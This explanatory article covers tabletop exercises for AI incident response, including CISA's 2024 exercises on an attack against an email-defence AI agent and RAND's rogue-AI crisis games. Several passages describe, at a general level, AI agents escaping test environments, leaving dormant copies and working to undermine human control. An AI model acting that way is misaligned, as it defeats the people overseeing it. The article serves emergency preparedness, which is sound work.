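# Tabletop exercises that test AI incident response plans

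## What a tabletop exercise is and what it can test

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a fictional emergency, without operating any real systems. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a sixty-minute exercise about artificial intelligence. The players take on roles and are given a video with grave geopolitical consequences, along with an AI tool for judging whether it is a deepfake. A data scientist then finds that the tool is biased, and the players have to decide what to do. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel uses the exercise to show organisations why they should prepare for AI failures.

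Emergency planners have long used tabletop exercises for floods, oil spills and cyberattacks, and more recently for AI emergencies. In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that AI risk was missing from the US government's National Preparedness Report. They recommended written plans with "triggers" (conditions agreed in advance for activating a plan) and regular drills whose results would be used to revise the plans. The case for drills comes from ordinary emergency management. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) starts from the rule that nobody should consider a plan reliable until it has been exercised and shown to work.

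In a tabletop exercise, as defined in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, people who hold roles in a plan meet in a classroom or in small groups, usually for two to eight hours. A facilitator leads them through a scenario and asks questions. The facilitator can also introduce new information, called injects, such as a weather forecast or a message that a second site has failed. Many exercises proceed in turns, each a round of briefing, discussion and decision, and the scenario moves forward between them. RAND, a US research organisation, simulates a meeting of the president's senior security advisers in two turns. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what the participants did and what should change.

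In a wargame, players respond to an opponent or a changing situation, and their decisions can alter what happens next. British civil emergency planners use a less military name, "stress test". In the Cabinet Office's version, a "red cell" plays the threat and opens each turn by announcing what has gone wrong. A "blue cell", made up of the people responsible for the response, explains what it would do, with help from supporting organisations in a "green cell". The red cell then challenges the answer. This exchange takes up about three fifths of the turn, and at the end the exercise director rules on which decisions carry over into the next turn. The distinction between wargames and tabletop exercises is not sharp in practice, since US doctrine allows games in which the designers wrote the consequences in advance.

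A tabletop exercise is conducted in words, so it provides evidence about what people know, what they think they are allowed to do and what they intend. It can reveal that two officials each believe the other has the authority to order a shutdown, or that nobody knows whom to call at an AI company at night. It can't show whether the shutdown would work, how long it would take, or whether the same official would give the order with real hospitals on the network. NIST has two other kinds of event for some of these questions. In functional exercises, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment, while tests measure equipment, for example by cutting the power to a system.

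### From objective to list of fixes

The Cabinet Office wants planners to settle the purpose of an exercise first. They state the problem as a single "master question", then choose the method, plan the analysis and write the scenario, in that order. For an AI emergency, the master question might be who can make a developer take a model offline, and on what evidence. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the technology company Booz Allen, told the journalist Billy Hurley that he asks every client why they want an exercise. He also sets separate objectives for different levels of staff. Technical staff might practise documented procedures while noting where they improvise, and executives might decide whether to pay a ransom. The security researcher Brian Donohue told Hurley that without a clear objective, people end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing measurable to show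 for it.

The next step is writing the scenario, and the most common mistake is making it too long. NIST warns that players given a long, detailed scenario spend their time dissecting it. A short one works better, as long as it is believable enough that players don't argue with it. The Cabinet Office also warns about optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance that things will go well, which affects scenario writers too.

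Planners of an AI exercise also have to choose what kind of incident to simulate. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two US government staff who work on AI standards, divides incidents into attacks on AI systems (a stolen model, poisoned training data) and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Security specialists tend to choose attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for more AI-specific exercises, and its sample scenarios are model theft, adversarial inputs and compromised training pipelines. But Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. That count ends before chatbots came into wide use and treats small and large harms alike, so it is a poor guide to which emergency would be worst. It is still a good reason to include some scenarios without an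 attacker.

NIST recommends inviting the people who have roles in the plan. Senior and operational staff should exercise separately at first, because they make different decisions, and then together to see whether they can coordinate. Choosing participants is harder for an AI incident because the developer has the model and the logs, the government has the legal powers, and the operator of the affected hospital or power grid suffers the outage. If the developer doesn't take part, officials have to guess what it could do, and the exercise then records their guesses. The Cabinet Office notes that classifying an exercise too high limits who can attend, while classifying it too low limits what they can discuss.

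Participants then need a briefing. NIST suggests sending any written guide about a week ahead, because people forget what they read earlier and don't read what arrives later. Those who have never learned their role under the plan should get training first, or they will spend the exercise working out what that role is. It is harder to decide how much of the scenario to reveal. If the aim is to rehearse readiness, the Cabinet Office suggests describing the scenario in only the vaguest terms, because nobody would know what was coming in a real emergency, and knowing in advance may also change how hard the crisis seems.

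Injects keep the exercise moving. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's doctrine for emergency exercises, planners of larger exercises draw up a timeline of injects and the actions they expect from players. If the players miss an important action, the control staff can send a "contingency inject" to give them another chance. This is sensible for training, since players who never call the regulator can't practise talking to one, but it makes test results harder to interpret. A report that the players alerted the regulator means much less if somebody prompted them, so readers of exercise results should want to know which decisions the players made without prompting.

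During the discussion, a facilitator can stifle learning by stepping in too often or let the group drift by stepping in too rarely. The Cabinet Office observes that players like to answer the question they would have preferred instead of the one they were asked, and that they commonly accept their own optimistic reasoning too readily. If players say "We would isolate the affected servers", a good facilitator asks which servers, who has the access, and what stops working once they are isolated.

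Someone other than the facilitator should take notes. NIST calls this person the data collector and recommends writing the evaluation criteria before the exercise, so that the collector knows what to look for. Otherwise the collector will record whatever seemed most interesting. Under the US doctrine, evaluators then compare what happened with what should have happened under existing plans, and look for the cause of any difference.

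The debrief has two parts. Right after play ends, the facilitator holds a short "hot" debrief (a "hotwash" in the US) about what went well, what didn't and why. The Cabinet Office recommends a "cold" debrief within a few weeks, when the evaluators have had time to analyse their notes. Without the cold debrief, organisers have only the first impressions of people who may be tired or pleased with their own performance.

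The last step is to list the fixes and give each one an owner. The US doctrine has organisers attach corrective actions to the after-action report, and NIST describes a plan coordinator who assigns action items to named staff and updates the plan. This step is easy to skip because everyone has gone back to work by then. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether it was done. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national capacities, includes among its criteria whether a country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, which a country can meet without changing any plan. In the Cabinet Office's view, an exercise that finds no problems suggests that the organisers should have exercised something else.

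### What an AI incident response plan contains

An incident response plan is a written document that sets out who detects, decides, contains, communicates and restores when something goes wrong. A playbook is such a plan for one kind of incident. Most AI plans borrow their order from cybersecurity, where NIST's long-standing cycle runs from preparation through detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, to post-incident activity. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out the steps that recent work on AI emergencies has in common and maps them onto that cycle. In rough form the correspondence looks like this:

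| Step in an AI plan | What responders must settle | Phase of the NIST cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has something gone wrong, and who would notice? | Detection and analysis |
| Verification | Is the report true, and is an AI system the cause? | Detection and analysis |
| Containment | How do we stop the harm from spreading? | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Removal of the threat | How do we make sure it can't start again? | Containment, eradication and recovery |
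| Recovery | What do we restore, and in what order? | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Exercises belong to the preparation phase, before any of these steps. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) notes that NIST replaced the old cycle in a new edition of its incident guide in April 2025. The old phases still appear in the industry framework in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) and in the template for public agencies in the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*.

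Some of the borrowed steps suit AI better than others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that current detection methods rely on developers' own testing before release and monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model without the developer seeing the changes.

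In ordinary software, engineers look for the bug and fix it. Microsoft warns that an AI system's bad behaviour can come from an interaction between training data, later adjustments, the user's context and the documents the system retrieves, and that investigators may never isolate a single defect. Brennen thinks finding the cause can take weeks. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, which sets out whether the system should keep running under supervision, run with fewer permissions or stop during those weeks.

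Separating containment from removal of the threat matters most in the extreme case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, containment means cutting a system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs to run, and in the longer term from factories and robots. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to step in, he favours circuit breakers that trip automatically, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against a system that is working to undermine human control, he favours a planned series of escalating measures. Containment alone is not enough against such a system, because it may have left dormant copies on other devices that could restart the incident if responders restore the network before removing the threat. Recovery has to cover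 damage from the response as well as from the incident, because shutting down networks or power itself does serious harm.

A tabletop can test that sequence by having someone demand, halfway through, that the network be turned back on. The players then have to say who decides that the threat is gone and how they would know.

For the plan of a single organisation, Brennen lists nine topics that an AI incident response policy should address:

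1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to sort incidents by urgency
4. how to reproduce and verify an incident
5. when to keep watching a system and when to stop it
6. how to preserve the affected systems and data as evidence
7. how to communicate during and after the incident
8. who is accountable for the response
9. who revises the policy over time

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, so it tests some parts of a response plan better than others. Players can find out in an hour that they disagree about who decides, or about whether to leave a misbehaving system running to learn from it. To find out whether they can reproduce a fault or preserve a model's logs properly, staff have to try it.

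A national emergency needs more than this, since no single organisation controls the response. Somani and colleagues propose that governments and developers first agree on what counts as loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. They also say governments should consider making developers report incidents and should protect employees who raise the alarm. The most serious gap they found is that there is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, a plan that names every responsible official can still fail because each official waits for another to declare an emergency.

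### Three different aims

Organisers run tabletop exercises for at least three purposes, and the meaning of the results depends on the purpose. NIST's guide is mainly about one of these, checking a written plan. The players bring the plan, the facilitator takes them through an incident, and the evaluators note where the plan is wrong, out of date or incomplete. This is the closest a tabletop exercise comes to a test, and it needs a plan specific enough for the evaluators to tell when it fails. Some plans this specific now exist. For instance, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

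Other exercises train people. They familiarise participants with their roles, each other and the kind of trouble AI can cause. The hour-long exercise with the deepfake detector is mostly of this kind. Participants may come away much better prepared, but their enthusiasm afterwards is not evidence that any plan works. The Cabinet Office also cautions against using exercises as a substitute for the rest of a training programme.

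Other exercises start without a plan and are used to find out what a plan would need. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran one on April 8, 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. Participants played the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and other agencies, as well as foreign governments, including China's. They had to work out whether the intelligence was true, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the problem.

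One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all, but he valued the workshop as a starting point.

The remark is one person's impression after a conference workshop. Nobody there was auditing the agencies' files, and a classified plan would not have been shared with participants. The Institute's account is also short, and it describes the questions the teams struggled with rather than the decisions they reached. So the simulation is weak evidence that the US government had no plan. It is more useful for identifying what a plan would have to cover, beginning with how to verify an alarming report when several agencies each have part of the information.

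Huang's second point is the harder one for planners, and others share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls preparing for unknown incidents a central challenge for incident response. One reasonable answer is to plan for the jobs that any incident would require rather than for a particular scenario. Somebody has to verify what happened, somebody needs the authority to cut off a system, and somebody has to tell the public. An exercise can show which of those jobs nobody has been assigned, even if its scenario never happens.

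### Scripts that nobody challenges

All three aims suffer if the players are only following a story. In July 2026 the UK Resilience Academy, the part of the Cabinet Office that trains emergency planners, complained that exercises too often follow a script that nobody wants to challenge, and that pointing out a flaw feels like criticising a colleague. The Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context*, a paper by Rob Grayston, proposes fixing this by borrowing from military wargaming and modelling real consequences, resource limits and time pressure. It covers formats ranging from matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions would achieve, to megagames with many teams.

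In a scripted AI exercise, officials can order a data centre offline, and the next inject will arrive just as it would have if they had done nothing. If the exercise simulates consequences, the same order can take down a hospital booking system that ran in the same building. Resource limits mean that the only engineers able to inspect the model can't also be at the second site, and a time limit forces the group to decide before it feels ready. Participants then have to make trade-offs that they could avoid in a discussion. Adding these pressures needn't take much more work. The Cabinet Office says that planning a stress test is broadly similar to planning a tabletop, though large stress tests need a proper control staff.

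One weakness is that someone has to decide what the consequences are. For ransomware or a flood, designers can draw on a long record of real cases. They have very little to draw on for an AI system that is copying itself between data centres, and whether containment succeeds in the game may depend mostly on how fast the designer assumed the system could spread. Players who lose then learn something about the designer's assumptions but perhaps not much about the plan. The Cabinet Office describes a partial solution, replaying the same events under conditions that range from optimistic to pessimistic. If the officials' plan works only when the AI system spreads slowly, they at least know that it depends on that assumption.

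## The US cybersecurity agency's exercises with AI companies in 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US government bodies and private companies defend their computer networks. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies, one to gather material for a plan and one to test a draft. The finished plan came out in January 2025. Many AI exercises have no written plan to test, so CISA's two exercises are an unusually clear example of what happens when there is one.

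The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership through which CISA plans with companies, led the event, and more than 50 specialists attended. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir sent people, as did several firms that sell security for AI systems. Government participants came from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Departments of Defense and Justice and the office of the director of national intelligence. CyberScoop reported in *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* that 15 companies took part and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

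CISA postponed involving operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, that are building AI into their own systems.

### The scenario, from alert to report

CISA told reporters very little about the scenario that week, which Axios's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* called standard practice. But Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) gave an outline, in which hackers had got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system.

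CISA also posted the scenario document the players had used. Jennifer Lyn Walker, an analyst at WaterISAC, which passes threat warnings to US water utilities, encouraged its members to reuse the document in their own exercises. She described it in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* as having three modules, with injects, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes".

The web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives. The organisers wanted to explore what information people could share about an attack on an AI-enabled system, examine how companies respond to such an incident as it unfolds in several stages, find weaknesses in the response plans of industry and government, and assess what each side needs from the other. Three of the four objectives explicitly mention information sharing, so the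 organisers had largely decided what the problem was before the exercises began.

Some of the government players stayed out of the first two modules and joined in the third. This is good design because in a real incident, officials arrive late and know less than the company's engineers, and somebody has to brief them while the incident is still going on. However, Washington Technology's account suggests that the organisers decided in advance when the government players would join. If so, participants could discuss whether to call the government, but officials would join in the third module regardless of the decision.

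The whole project depends on that decision, and the checklist that CISA later attached to its playbook shows how much it involves. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) reproduces the checklist in full. Suppose, in keeping with the exercise's premise, that a company's security team notices its email agent letting through messages it should have stopped.

The team first has to say whether the event is an incident, an attempted attack or suspicious activity, and how confident it is. This can be hard to tell with an AI agent, because the agent may simply have made a mistake. The team then has to give the details that belong in any cyberattack report: how the attacker got in, which internet addresses and domains were involved, and when each was active.

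CISA then asks for the AI model's name, version, architecture and source, whatever the company knows about the developer, and any outside platforms or software libraries in use. It also asks for the prompt that fooled the system and the response, so that other defenders can see how the trick works. A company that customised somebody else's model may not know all of this and would have to ask its supplier.

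The team then assesses how many users the attack affected, what information they lost, and which outside systems the agent could reach directly. It reports any repair, such as rolling the model back to an earlier version. If it has a suspect, it marks the identification as unverified, speculative or confirmed.

Few people could answer all of this on the first day. CISA accepts incomplete reports and asks its partners to share "early and often", which is right if the aim is to warn other companies while the attackers are still active.

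The company must then decide whether to send the report to CISA. If it does, CISA can compare the report with others, remove the company's identity and warn organisations that have the same agent. CISA may also notify other victims or work with partners to disrupt the attackers' infrastructure. The company can limit who sees its information by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for documents that specify with whom recipients may share them.

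The argument against sharing is that the company would be admitting a weakness to the government and potentially to a group of firms that includes its competitors. A federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is meant to ease this concern. CISA explained in January 2025 that companies that share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" in the way the act prescribes keep their legal privilege and the protection of their proprietary information. Regulators may not use the material for enforcement, and it is exempt from freedom of information requests. The act also offers liability protection.

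But the act covers AI-related information only if it fits those two legal categories. An attacker's internet address fits easily, but the architecture of the company's own model or a description of its training data seems much harder to fit. The legal protection is therefore probably weakest for the AI-specific part of the checklist, and a cautious lawyer might cut those answers before the report goes out.

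### From the draft to the published playbook

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in the second half of 2024. This time the infrastructure operators attended alongside AI companies, and they worked with a draft of what CISA then called the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA says about 150 specialists attended the two exercises. A little over 50 attended in June, so about 100 may have taken part in the second, or more if some attended both.

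CISA seems to have changed its mind about when to test the playbook. Washington Technology reported in June that the agency would test it after releasing it, while Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that he hoped to hold another exercise first. Testing before release was the better choice because the players could still affect the text. However, they tested a draft, and CISA has not announced a similar exercise for the version it published on 14 January 2025.

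CISA says the exercises helped refine the playbook but names no provision that either exercise changed. Its page for the series includes neither the draft playbook nor the second scenario, so readers can't compare the draft with the final version. Cisco, whose staff took part in the exercises, wrote in *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* that the second exercise had made the playbook practical and actionable, but it gave no example either.

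Between June and January, the words "Security Incident" were dropped from the title, which became the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. In June, Romans told CyberScoop that an AI system might itself be in jeopardy, or that the threat might be to another system that an AI had created. He said part of the job was to establish a shared vocabulary with companies new to the field. By January the agency had firmly limited the scope, excluding fairness and risks to human life, health, property and the environment, and it told organisations to handle those under their own procedures.

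That boundary is defensible for a cybersecurity agency, but it can awkwardly split a single emergency. If hackers tamper with a hospital's diagnostic model, the playbook covers the intrusion but not the danger to patients.

The playbook is also narrower than a typical incident response plan. CISA's fact sheet describes what companies might report and what the agency may do with the reports, but not who can order a developer to take a model offline or who decides that a system is safe to restart. The playbook is voluntary, and CISA states that it creates no requirements and overrides no existing ones. Even a perfect exercise of it would therefore have tested mainly how companies and government communicate.

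### Which lessons came out

CISA published the first scenario, the objectives, the playbook and the fact sheet. Its page for the series does not include an after-action report for either exercise or describe what the participants decided, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies would have reported the email attack or how long they would have waited.

The agency does publish such reports for other exercises. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) is a full after-action report on an exercise from the same year, and it is marked for unlimited distribution. There may be good reasons for treating the AI companies differently. They were discussing their weaknesses in front of rivals, and some might have declined to take part if they had expected a public report. The agency could still have published the lessons without naming the companies, which is roughly what it offers to do with real incident reports.

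A few participants have described what they got from the exercises. Romans told Axios that CISA had learned whom to contact in the private sector about an AI incident, and that companies had learned whom to contact in government. This finding is modest but believable, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to get it. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks valued the chance to discuss current threats and guess at future ones. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists trust between government and industry, quick and secure ways to exchange information, and the safety of the open-source models and libraries that others build on. Most security professionals could have written that list before the exercise, so readers learn little from it about what happened there.

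The most useful public account is *Thoughts*, a blog post by a participant, josephtlucas. He praised CISA for running the exercise well and wanted more of them, but argued that its central problem, "information sharing", was too broad because so much depends on who is sharing what with whom. A large collaborative group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and powers, and companies may see them differently. He suspected that the channels for sharing might already be adequate, and that companies hold back because the risks of sharing seem greater than the benefits.

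If he is right, a better checklist won't help much. An exercise could test this by giving each company private instructions about, for example, a pending sale, a contract that forbids disclosure, or a customer in the same room, and counting how many companies report.

He also doubted that AI incidents need special treatment. His first impression was that AI is a technique spreading through many fields, and that their existing arrangements are robust enough to adapt. Other participants disagreed, telling Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system requires a different playbook from a typical hack. The email scenario partly supports both views. Much of the checklist would suit any phishing attack, but a defender who never records the prompt that fooled the agent will have trouble explaining what went wrong.

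### How hard the test was

The June exercise took place before the playbook existed, so it belongs with the exercises that people run to find out what a plan would need. Only the exercise at Scale AI tested a plan, and there are several reasons to think the test was easy.

One is the list of "desired discussion outcomes", if the second scenario followed the same format as the first. An evaluator can use this list to record what the players raise unaided, but a facilitator can also use it to steer the conversation until every item has come up. CISA hasn't published how the list was used or how often the players needed help.

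The JCDC led both the drafting and the exercises, so it was also evaluating its own work. The team that heard complaints could change the text, but it also decided which complaints counted as flaws. Several of the participating companies then supplied approving quotations for the press release. CISA may have found many problems and fixed them all, but the public record doesn't show whether it found any.

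The bigger difficulty is that a voluntary plan is very hard to fail. A company that took part in the exercise and decided to tell the government nothing would have been acting within the playbook. To learn something from such a company, the planners would have needed their own standard, for example that CISA should have enough information to warn other users of the same agent within six hours. If the players missed that standard, everyone could then discuss why.

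### What happened to the playbook afterwards

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook, which the agency called a living document. There is no public sign that the agency has since revised the playbook, exercised it again or used it in a real incident. The agency still describes the playbook as forthcoming on its page for the exercise series.

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that it had responded to numerous attacks in which hackers used AI agents, and it urged organisations to exercise their response plans and name the people with authority to contain an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes the alert in detail but does not mention the playbook. This is weak evidence that the playbook has been neglected, because the hackers were using AI against ordinary networks, while the playbook mainly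 covers attacks on AI systems. Companies may also have used the checklist without announcing it.

The federal government has continued to hold AI exercises with industry, but for other purposes. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes one held at the Pentagon in April 2026 and set in a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The Army wanted to speed up its own use of AI in cyber defence.

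Policy on AI incidents has meanwhile moved to other documents. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to build AI into the incident response practices that already exist in the public and private sectors. The passage, which Raunak and Cihon quote in their slides, starts from the premise that AI systems will sometimes fail and that critical services need protection when they do. The plan divided the work between several bodies:

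- NIST's AI centre was to work with industry so that standards, response frameworks and the equipment of incident response teams take account of AI. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan's example of such equipment, "fly-away kits", which responders can carry to the site.
- CISA was to update its Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks, which are separate from the AI playbook of 2025. According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, the new versions should make security chiefs coordinate with their agencies' chief AI officers and privacy officials.
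- A new information sharing centre for AI was to pass threat warnings between government and industry, on the model of those that energy and finance already have, as AEI's *AI in the Cyber Trenches* explains.

NIST followed up with a workshop on 14 May 2026, where more than 400 participants described problems that could easily have come up in the 2024 email scenario. Cutting off one infected computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent holds passwords and permissions for other services. Ordinary monitoring tools may miss the malicious prompt. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the fault, since the same system can respond differently to similar conditions. Participants also suggested tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

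NIST announced in its report on the workshop that it would update its main incident response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour. The second part would cover much of what CISA had ruled out of scope in January 2025.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because of an executive order mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but the practices apply to systems that exist now.

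Their main novelty is the "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, either on the task or to keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. The hackers' trick in the 2024 scenario would therefore still count as a cyberattack, while an agent that escaped a test environment on its own would be a control incident. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses.

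NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, shutdown policies that also cover the failure of a monitoring system, and a check that every containment measure works before anyone restarts an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also describes where the reports should go, which differs from the destination in CISA's playbook.

| | CISA's playbook (January 2025) | Joint practices (October 2026) |
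|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Attacks on AI systems, and weaknesses in them | AI agents acting outside their instructions |
| Role of the AI system | Usually the target | The source |
| Lesser events to report | Attempted attacks, scanning, suspicious activity | Near-misses |
| Where voluntary reports go | CISA, through the JCDC | NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre |
| Telling the public | CISA may publish what it learns, within the sender's limits | Organisations share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

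The two kinds of incident can overlap. Suppose an agent under evaluation breaks out of its test environment and into a water company's network. For the developer, this is a control incident, and under the practices its voluntary report would go to NIST and the NSA. For the water company, it is a cyberattack, which it would probably report to CISA. Each company has only part of the evidence, and the water company may not know that an AI agent was responsible. NIST has said that exercises could help it decide which gaps to work on first. An exercise based on this scenario would need only two teams, two phone numbers and a rule that government officials join only after someone calls them.

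## RAND's rogue-AI cyberattack exercise with US officials

If an AI developer and a water company each held half the evidence about an attack, the US President would have to decide how the country responds, advised by the cabinet secretaries and agency heads on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. RAND simulated a meeting of this committee four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack that might have come from China turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls. Unlike the companies at CISA's second exercise, which had a draft playbook to criticise, RAND's players had no playbook. RAND wanted to find out what they would wish they had.

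### From nuclear weapons to AI

RAND researchers devised the "The Day After" format for nuclear crises. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe exercises they ran for the US Air Force after the Soviet Union broke up. Teams of six to 12 people acted as advisers to the President. Each team began on "the day of" a dangerous change, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons, then moved to "the day after" somebody had used one. It then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered what policies could have prevented or softened the crisis, a method planners call backcasting. At each step the team wrote the President a decision memo.

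Millot and colleagues considered several other methods. A review of the literature would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, but each game might have gone differently, making the teams' answers hard to compare. Running such games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players. So they gave every team the same crisis and accepted that no opponent would respond to the players' moves, a tradeoff the AI version also makes.

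In all, 239 people from Congress, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, newspapers and research institutes took part in at least one of the four nuclear scenarios. Millot and colleagues listed the participants by name. They did not claim that their findings were statistically relevant, but they thought they had found the main schools of thought in Washington, including a fairly radical one that wanted to examine cutting the world's arsenals to a handful of weapons.

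In 1995 RAND used the method on cyberattacks, at the request of the Defense Department. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the scenario, a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia around the year 2000 in which attacks on computer networks reach the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times in changing versions. The players' main difficulty, which also appears in the 2025 report, was that they might not know an attack was under way or who was behind it. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down a whole infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis, whereas every group in 2025 wanted to shut things down.

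Molander and colleagues also noticed that players almost always thought the threat was graver at the end of the exercise than at the beginning. This is not very surprising, because the designers had deliberately packed the most serious threats they had come across into one short crisis. Players had learned something about cyberattacks, but they had also sat through a frightening story, and it is hard to say how much each changed their view. The same doubt applies to what RAND's players asked for thirty years later.

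### Two hours and no homework

The new version is called "Day After AGI". Many people define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting, and the players take the other seats on the committee. They represent the interests of their departments but don't have to imitate any real office-holder. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is the same as today's except for any changes specified in the scenario.

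In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend one to the President. In turn 2, the crisis worsens or develops unexpectedly, and the players repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions, though knowing the outcome may colour their judgement. Some groups also backcast, which is the part of the method that deals most directly with preparation. RAND has made this step optional, whereas every team in the nuclear exercises had to work through "the day before".

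Participants don't have to prepare, which is nearly the opposite of what NIST advises for exercises that test a plan. RAND dropped preparation so that it could run the same crisis many times with different kinds of people. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, and the number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. But an analyst who plays the Treasury Secretary for two hours can show RAND which questions an intelligent person would think of in that role, and not much about what the Treasury could actually do.

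### Does AI policy have to wait for a crisis?

RAND based these games on an argument by Smith and colleagues that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain in their details, that the United States probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and incidents that demand a response, which would make preparing for those crises the useful thing to do beforehand. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of this research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

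In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) describe how crises upset the foreign policy plans of three US presidents. (Predd also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report.) George W. Bush planned to reduce US commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and the invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a predictable relationship with Russia. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could see many of the underlying forces in advance but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take.

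Chorev and Predd picked these crises because they are good examples of a crisis changing policy. They leave out both the alarming events that didn't change policy and the policies that governments made without a crisis, such as CISA's AI playbook and the White House's 2025 action plan.

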